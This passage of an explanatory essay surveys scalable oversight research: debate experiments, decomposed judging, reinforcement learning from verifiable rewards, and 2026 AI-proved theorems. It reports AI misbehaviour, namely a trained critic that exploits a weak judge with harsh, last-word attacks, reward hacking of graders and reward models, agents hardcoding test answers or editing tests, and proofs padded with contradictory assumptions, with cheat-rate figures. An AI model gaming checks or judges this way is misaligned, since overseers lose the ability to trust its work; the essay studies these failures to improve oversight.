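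Where debate helped, it mostly stopped judges from approving bad solutions. The critic's first message provided nearly all the benefit, and further rounds changed few verdicts. In the programming tests, giving the judge a second independent consultant did not help, so the gain did not come simply from more text or computation.

In the successful pairings, the judge's score was within 3 points of the critic's. The judge was about as good as the critic but no better, so a developer who trusted the critic could have used its verdicts directly. A separate judge is useful mainly when the critic may be dishonest. These critics had no particular reason to lie, since they could agree with the proposer and the researchers weren't training them to win.

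### Why the results differ

These findings are consistent with the idea that debate helps when it gives judges something they lack and can check. Khan's judges lacked the story but could rely on the verified quotations. In the three successful pairings of Elasky and colleagues, the judges lacked the critic's ability to find errors but could test an objection once they heard it. Carro's stronger AI judges already knew most of the answers, so debate had little to add and could introduce doubt.

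Being able to check an argument may be the harder condition to meet. In 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind rewarded a critic for convincing a fixed judge of the correct verdict, and it learned only slowly. A critic trained to give verdicts itself learned to classify solutions accurately, so a critic can detect that a proof is wrong and still fail to convince the judge.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the debaters are moderately more capable than the judge. The judge learns little if the gap is too small and can't evaluate the arguments if it is too large. This would explain why Gemma did so badly, but they present the idea as tentative because they did not vary the gap directly. The human judges are harder to explain, since they probably knew the least about these topics and yet benefited from debate. They may be better than a small model at weighing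 a short argument about an unfamiliar topic.

Evidence about wider gaps between judge and system is discouraging. According to Elasky and colleagues' summary, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared four oversight games and found that debate held up best, but that oversight succeeded less often in all four as the overseen system became stronger.

### Splitting a judgment into parts

Decomposition is meant to keep each judgment easy as the whole task gets harder. In the 2018 amplification experiments described earlier, each level of splitting reduced accuracy only slightly, but a hand-written program took the person's place, so the experiments did not test human judgment.

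In 2021, Jeffrey Wu and colleagues at OpenAI used decomposition to summarize whole books in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. A version of GPT-3 summarized short sections, then summarized groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary remained. People could supervise each step without having read the book. The final summaries were usually sensible, but they matched the quality of human-written ones for only about 5% of books.

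When a long text is summarized in levels, each level draws only on the one below it. If every level keeps 90% of the important points, about 73% remain after three levels. A person who compares a summary only with the material directly beneath it won't notice a plot twist that was dropped two levels earlier, so each step can earn a good rating while the final summary omits something essential.

Splitting up the evaluation of an argument causes a different problem. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. Judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on single steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

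For example, suppose ten judges each check one step of a ten-step argument, and each is right 90% of the time, independently of the others. The table gives the chance that the argument is accepted under each of two rules.

| Rule | Sound argument | Argument with one bad step |
|---|---|---|
| Reject if anyone objects | 35% | 4% |
| Reject if at least two object | 74% | 43% |

The strict rule rejects most sound arguments, and the lenient one accepts many flawed ones. A single judge who read the whole argument and was right 80% of the time would do better overall than either panel. Decomposition helps only if the small checks are easy enough that people make far fewer mistakes on them. If each judge were right 99% of the time, the strict rule would accept 90% of sound arguments and only 1% of flawed ones.

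Zhang and colleagues also ran a test in 2026 with language models in both roles. One model answered difficult questions, many of them in graduate-level science, and the other challenged details of its argument before accepting the answer or asking for a revision. The answers accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. When the researchers told the first model to defend a wrong answer, the second rejected most of its attempts. No people took part, so the test doesn't show how reliably a person could do this checking.

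### From a better judge to a better system

Nearly all of these debate experiments measure whether the judge reaches the right verdict. A developer who trains a system on those verdicts also needs to know whether the system's answers improve, and how accurate the verdicts remain once the system learns how to win debates.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points when models were trained to win debates against copies of themselves. Similar training for consultants produced no gain. This shows that training to win need not make debates more misleading, but the study measures only the judge's accuracy.

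Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026) measures the answers directly. The group generated 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution, then favored the solutions that a weaker judge rated highest. In programming, selecting on the judge's opinion alone made the chosen solutions less accurate, as expected from overoptimization. Adding a critic removed this effect. Letting the proposer reply helped on programming problems and puzzles but hurt on formal mathematical proofs.

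Selecting the most damaging critiques instead of using ordinary ones made no significant difference. This seems to conflict with Google DeepMind's training runs, in which a critic helped only if it trained alongside the system. This may be because Arcadia's method selects answers separately for each question, so it can't learn a trick on one question and reuse it on the next, as a system in training can. Its critics may therefore have had fewer tricks to counter. The main experiments also covered only 28 questions, too few to detect a small benefit.

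Wells and colleagues (2026), in a research update on reinforcement learning in debate games, trained a proposer and a critic on competition mathematics problems, with a much smaller model as the judge. The proposer's accuracy rose more than it did with the judge alone, but less than it did with training on correct answers. The critic learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotional language, whether or not it contained a mistake. In the longer version of the debate, the critic would first agree that a solution looked correct, then denounce it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The proposer kept improving even though the judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

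This is possible because training compares several attempts at the same problem and rewards those that score above the group's average. Suppose 60% of solutions are correct, and the judge at first accepts 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Its verdicts are right 72% of the time. After the critic learns to attack every solution, the judge accepts 20% of the correct ones and 5% of the wrong ones. Its verdicts are now right only half the time, but it is four times as likely to accept a correct solution as a wrong one, so training continues to favor correct solutions.

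The result comes from one training run per method, on problems the proposer could already mostly solve. With a stronger judge, debate had no clear advantage over the judge alone. Wells and colleagues attribute the critic's behavior to a flaw in the rules, which reward the critic for every rejection and give it the last word.

A judge's accuracy is therefore an imperfect guide to what training will produce. To train a better system, the judge must favor better answers over worse ones at least some of the time, and debate can help with that. But most experiments test this on arguments from models that have not yet learned to exploit the judge. Elasky and colleagues also acknowledge that better labels don't guarantee that a system trained on them will improve.

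## How far do checkable outcomes reach outside games?

In Google DeepMind's debate experiments, the model that learned from correct answers did better than the models that learned from a judge's verdicts. Developers can leave the judge out wherever a program can check the work. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models this way, using a signal similar to the final score of a game of Go.

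### Training against a checker

One round of RLVR goes like this:

1. The developer gives the model a problem that comes with an automatic check.
2. The model writes several attempts, usually reasoning at length before each answer.
3. The checker gives each attempt a reward, typically 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.
4. Training makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

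A common rule for the last step, *group relative policy optimization*, gives attempt $i$ the weight

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

where $r$ stands for the rewards of all the attempts at the same problem. If 4 of 16 attempts pass, each of them gets a weight of +1.73 and each failed attempt gets −0.58. If only one passes, its weight is +3.87, so a rare success gets a stronger push. If all 16 fail, there is nothing to compare and the model learns nothing from the problem.

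Developers commonly use three kinds of checker.

| Checker | What it does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Answer match | Compares the final answer with a stored one | Bad reasoning that ends in the right answer |
| Test suite | Runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the outputs | Mistakes on inputs nobody chose |
| Proof checker | Confirms that each step follows from definitions and earlier results | A formal statement that differs from the intended one |

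*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason from such checks without human examples of reasoning. It earned equally weighted rewards for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. Its accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for high school students, rose from about 16% to more than 70%. The developers avoided neural reward models for these tasks because they had seen reward hacking with such models in long training runs.

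*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that uses the strictest of the three checkers. A language model first turned about a million mathematics problems into some 80 million formal statements in Lean. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove each one. A network suggested proof steps, a tree search explored them, and Lean rejected any step that did not follow. The network learned from the proofs Lean accepted. For very hard problems, AlphaProof also generated many variants and trained on those before returning to the original. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five human contestants solved.

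A human approver's rating includes the approver's doubts about anything unfamiliar. The proof checker Lean accepts any proof whose steps are all valid, however strange. Training with Lean can therefore reward a proof that no approver would have thought of, or could follow in the time available. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, the computer scientist Henry Yuen discusses OpenAI's proof for a problem he had left open in 2016. Because the proof has a Lean version, he presumes it is correct, but he expects to need some time to digest it.

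### What AI systems had proved by late 2026

By December 2026, AI systems had settled several famous open problems. People still did some of the checking.

| Result | Month in 2026 | What checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős's unit-distance conjecture in geometry is false | May | Mathematicians |
| The Navier–Stokes equations for fluids can "blow up" | September | Lean |
| The local smoothing conjecture is true | October | Lean |
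| The exponential time hypothesis, about how slowly computers must solve certain logic problems, is false | October | Lean |
| The Riemann hypothesis is true | November | Lean and several independent proof checkers |
| A deterministic algorithm finds minimum spanning trees in linear time | November | Its three human authors |
| The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture is false | December | Lean, for one counterexample |

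The 1991 local smoothing conjecture limits how long waves can stay sharply focused. OpenAI proved it in every dimension, which also settles the Kakeya conjecture, and published the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. According to Yang Liang's report for the Chinese news site DoNews (2026), the AI-written proof dates from October 18 and the Lean version from the next day. For a theoretical physics result announced at the same time, OpenAI turned to expert reviewers, including a Nobel laureate. OpenAI calls the manuscripts "raw research data" and asked outside experts to organize groups to understand them.

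The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the distribution of the prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude and published the proof only in Lean, in 17 million lines. He said he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics around it. A person reading one line per second would need about 590 eight-hour days to read the proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists a run by one independent checker that took 28 minutes.

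The spanning tree algorithm connects all the points of a network using the links with the smallest total weight, in time proportional to the network's size. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted it on November 23. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported on his blog that month. Their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify the work. A test suite could not have replaced their checking, because running an algorithm on a million networks doesn't show that it is correct and fast on every network. Showing that takes a proof, which someone has to read or formalize. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), which cites their paper, provides Lean files for its own results on a related problem.

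Formal proof is also becoming routine for less famous problems. Google DeepMind researchers built an agent in which a language model proposes proof strategies and Lean checks each step. It solved nine open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős's collection for a few hundred dollars each, according to The Brief (2026).

These results show that an AI system can produce correct work that its overseers couldn't have produced and couldn't at first understand. It's unclear from the results how much RLVR contributed, because a checker can certify a proof regardless of how the model learned to write it.

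### New ability or better aim?

Does RLVR teach a model to solve new problems, or does it make the model more reliable at problems it could already solve with luck? Researchers usually measure this by *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that at least one succeeds is

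$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

Suppose a test has 100 problems. Before training, a model has a 10% chance per attempt of solving each of 80 problems and no chance of solving the other 20. After training, it has a 90% chance per attempt on each of 60 problems and no chance on the other 40.

| Attempts per problem ($k$) | pass@k before training | pass@k after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 54% |
| 10 | 52% | 60% |
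| 100 | 80% | 60% |

The trained model does far better when given one attempt, but it can no longer solve 20 problems that the original model solved occasionally.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), by Yang Yue and colleagues, reports this pattern across several model families and training algorithms, in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Trained models did better at $k=1$, but their base models did better at large $k$. The trained models also used lines of reasoning that their base models already produced some of the time. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model limits what RLVR can achieve. Distillation from a stronger teacher, by contrast, did add new patterns of reasoning.

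One objection is that answer matching counts a problem as solved even if the model guessed the answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random would have a 63% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,000 attempts. Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt only if its reasoning was also correct, and found the trained models ahead at every $k$. But they needed an AI judge to assess the reasoning, so their measure is not fully checkable.

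The same narrowing occurs with proof checkers, which a guess doesn't pass, so lucky guesses can't be the whole explanation. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) trained a model to write Lean proofs. Standard training mostly reinforced proofs that the model already found likely, and the trained model did worse than the original when both were given many attempts. An extra reward for unlikely correct proofs largely fixed this. The narrowing therefore depends on the training algorithm as well as the checker.

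Other replies involve changing which problems the model practices on. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts will fail all 16 attempts in a group 99.8% of the time, so it will almost never learn from that problem. If practice on easier problems raises its chance to 1 in 20, a group of 16 contains a success 56% of the time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that such a curriculum can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model. AlphaProof similarly practices on variants of a hard problem.

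*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) tested when such gains appear, using artificial problems so that the researchers knew exactly what the model had seen before. Reinforcement learning improved pass@128 only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the training problems were just beyond what the model could reliably do. This is probably the best way to reconcile the two sides. If so, Yue and colleagues correctly described much of the training of their time, but they did not show a limit on what such training can do.

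Even if RLVR only sharpens a model, the model may still exceed its approver. Training would then be limited to the base model's range, but that range may include solutions that no approver would have found or recognized. The checker picks out those solutions, and training makes the model produce them often. A model also could not have copied a proof of the Riemann hypothesis from human text, because human text contained no such proof.

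### Work without a checker

After the Riemann proof, Yudkowsky wrote that its methods should generalize to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test" (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). How far that reaches depends on how much valuable work can be tested. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. The models' shortfall on Epoch AI's staff tasks is consistent with that gap, but the need to gather their own context may explain the shortfall just as well as the lack of a checker.

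Even mathematics is only partly checkable when the proofs are in prose. OpenAI tried ten research problems in February 2026 and remarked in *Our First Proof submissions* that correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

The developers of DeepSeek-R1 relied on human approval for open-ended work. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), they first trained on rule-based rewards alone, then added a model of human preferences in the last stage to make answers more helpful and safer. They used the preference rewards for only the final 400 steps of that stage, because longer training with them led to reward hacking. Three other approaches are meant to come closer to a real check.

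**Rubrics.** An expert writes a list of criteria for each task, and an AI grader decides which ones an answer meets. With weights $w_j$, and $c_j$ equal to 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if not, the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

For a question about chest pain, a rubric might give 5 points for advising emergency care, 2 for asking about medication and 1 for plain language. An answer that does the first and the last earns $6/8 = 0.75$. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used scores like this as the reward for training models. On HealthBench, a test of health conversations, these models beat models trained on a grader's single overall score by up to about 30%. But HealthBench also scores answers by rubrics, so the result shows that the models learned to satisfy criteria like those they had trained on. An answer earns nothing for a merit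 that the expert who wrote the rubric did not think of. Rubrics therefore keep much of the limit set by the approver's competence, although a rubric can combine the knowledge of many experts, who can take their time writing it.

For *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), Shao, Luo and colleagues trained a grader to score prose proofs, starting from proofs that experts had scored. At first the grader could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the correct low score, even if it invented the flaws it reported. The researchers added a second grader to check whether the reported flaws were real. A model trained using these graders reached gold-medal level on problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. This is strong evidence that a trained grader can support real improvement, at least in a subject where experts agree on what counts as a flaw. A grader for business strategy would have to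 learn from experts who often disagree about flaws.

**Delayed results.** Some questions have no answer yet but will have one. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a model of 14 billion parameters on questions from prediction markets. A suitable reward for a forecast $p$ is

$$1-(p-y)^2,$$

where $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% earns 0.96 if the event happens and 0.36 if not, and a forecaster does best on average by stating its true probability. The model roughly matched OpenAI's much larger o1 in accuracy, and its stated probabilities were more reliable. The researchers did not have to wait for the future, because they could use events that had already happened but were too recent for the model to know about.

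It is harder to train a system this way to choose actions than to make forecasts. A developer can score 16 different forecasts of the same election, but a city can't build 16 transit networks and compare them ten years later. It sees the result of only the network it built, and that result also depends on the economy and other factors. People can shorten the wait by using a simulation or an early indicator, such as ridership in the first month, but then they have to judge how well the substitute predicts what they care about.

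### Who writes the check

A checker lets people judge one check instead of many solutions, which usually saves a great deal of work. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four conditions for trusting the proof: the formal statement is the right one, the code compiles, the code proves that statement, and the proof is valid. Programs checked the last three. For the first, the communities relied on experts in Lean and number theory, who had vetted the statement when it was added to Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. The statement is only a few lines long, so people could check it and leave the other 17 million lines to machines.

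In training, a mismatch between a formal statement and the original problem does little harm, since AlphaProof can learn from proving any well-formed statement. At the Olympiad, where the exact problem mattered, people translated the problems into Lean by hand. Few formal statements get that much attention. OpenAI's release of October 6 covered 372 open problems, and 42% of the results came with a complete Lean certificate. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) wrote in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

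A certificate can also cover less than the paper it comes with. One exotic sphere, meaning a space with the topology of the four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure, is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Lean accepted OpenAI's proof that one exists. But OpenAI also claims in its six papers that infinitely many exist, as GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) points out, and the certificate doesn't cover that claim.

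Rute (2025), writing in a forum for users of the proof checker Lean, warned that an AI system could make a proof look believable by adding contradictory assumptions to a theorem, though he had rarely seen this done. For example, if a theorem assumes that some whole number is both even and odd, Lean will accept a "proof" of any conclusion, because anything follows from a contradiction. AI models also became good at finding bugs in proof checkers in 2026, and some people worried that an agent might exploit a bug rather than write a difficult proof. Breitner (2026) says in *Riemann con leche* that he has not seen an agent do this unless asked to. He built a checker that comes with a proof that it never accepts a false statement, and the Lean community used it on the Riemann proof.

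Ordinary software tests are much easier to pass without doing the task. Suppose a developer wants a program that finds the largest number in a list, and tests it on two lists whose answers are 5 and 8. A program could pass by recognizing those two lists and printing the matching answer, even if it couldn't find the largest number in any other list. An agent with access to the test files might also change the tests.

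Gray Swan, a security company, measures how often AI agents cheat on tasks and publishes the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026). Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The highest rates were 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The scenarios may not resemble ordinary use, and the rates don't show how much of the cheating came from RLVR. But the wide gap between current models suggests that developers can reduce cheating a lot.

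Even a low rate of false passes can matter during training. Suppose a model can't solve a certain problem, but 0.8% of its attempts pass the tests with a trick. About 12% of groups of 16 attempts will contain at least one such pass. If a group contains exactly one, that attempt gets the full weight of +3.87, and training makes the trick more common. The pass rate goes up just as it would if the model had learned to solve the problem, so to tell the two apart, someone has to read the solutions or write a test that the trick fails.
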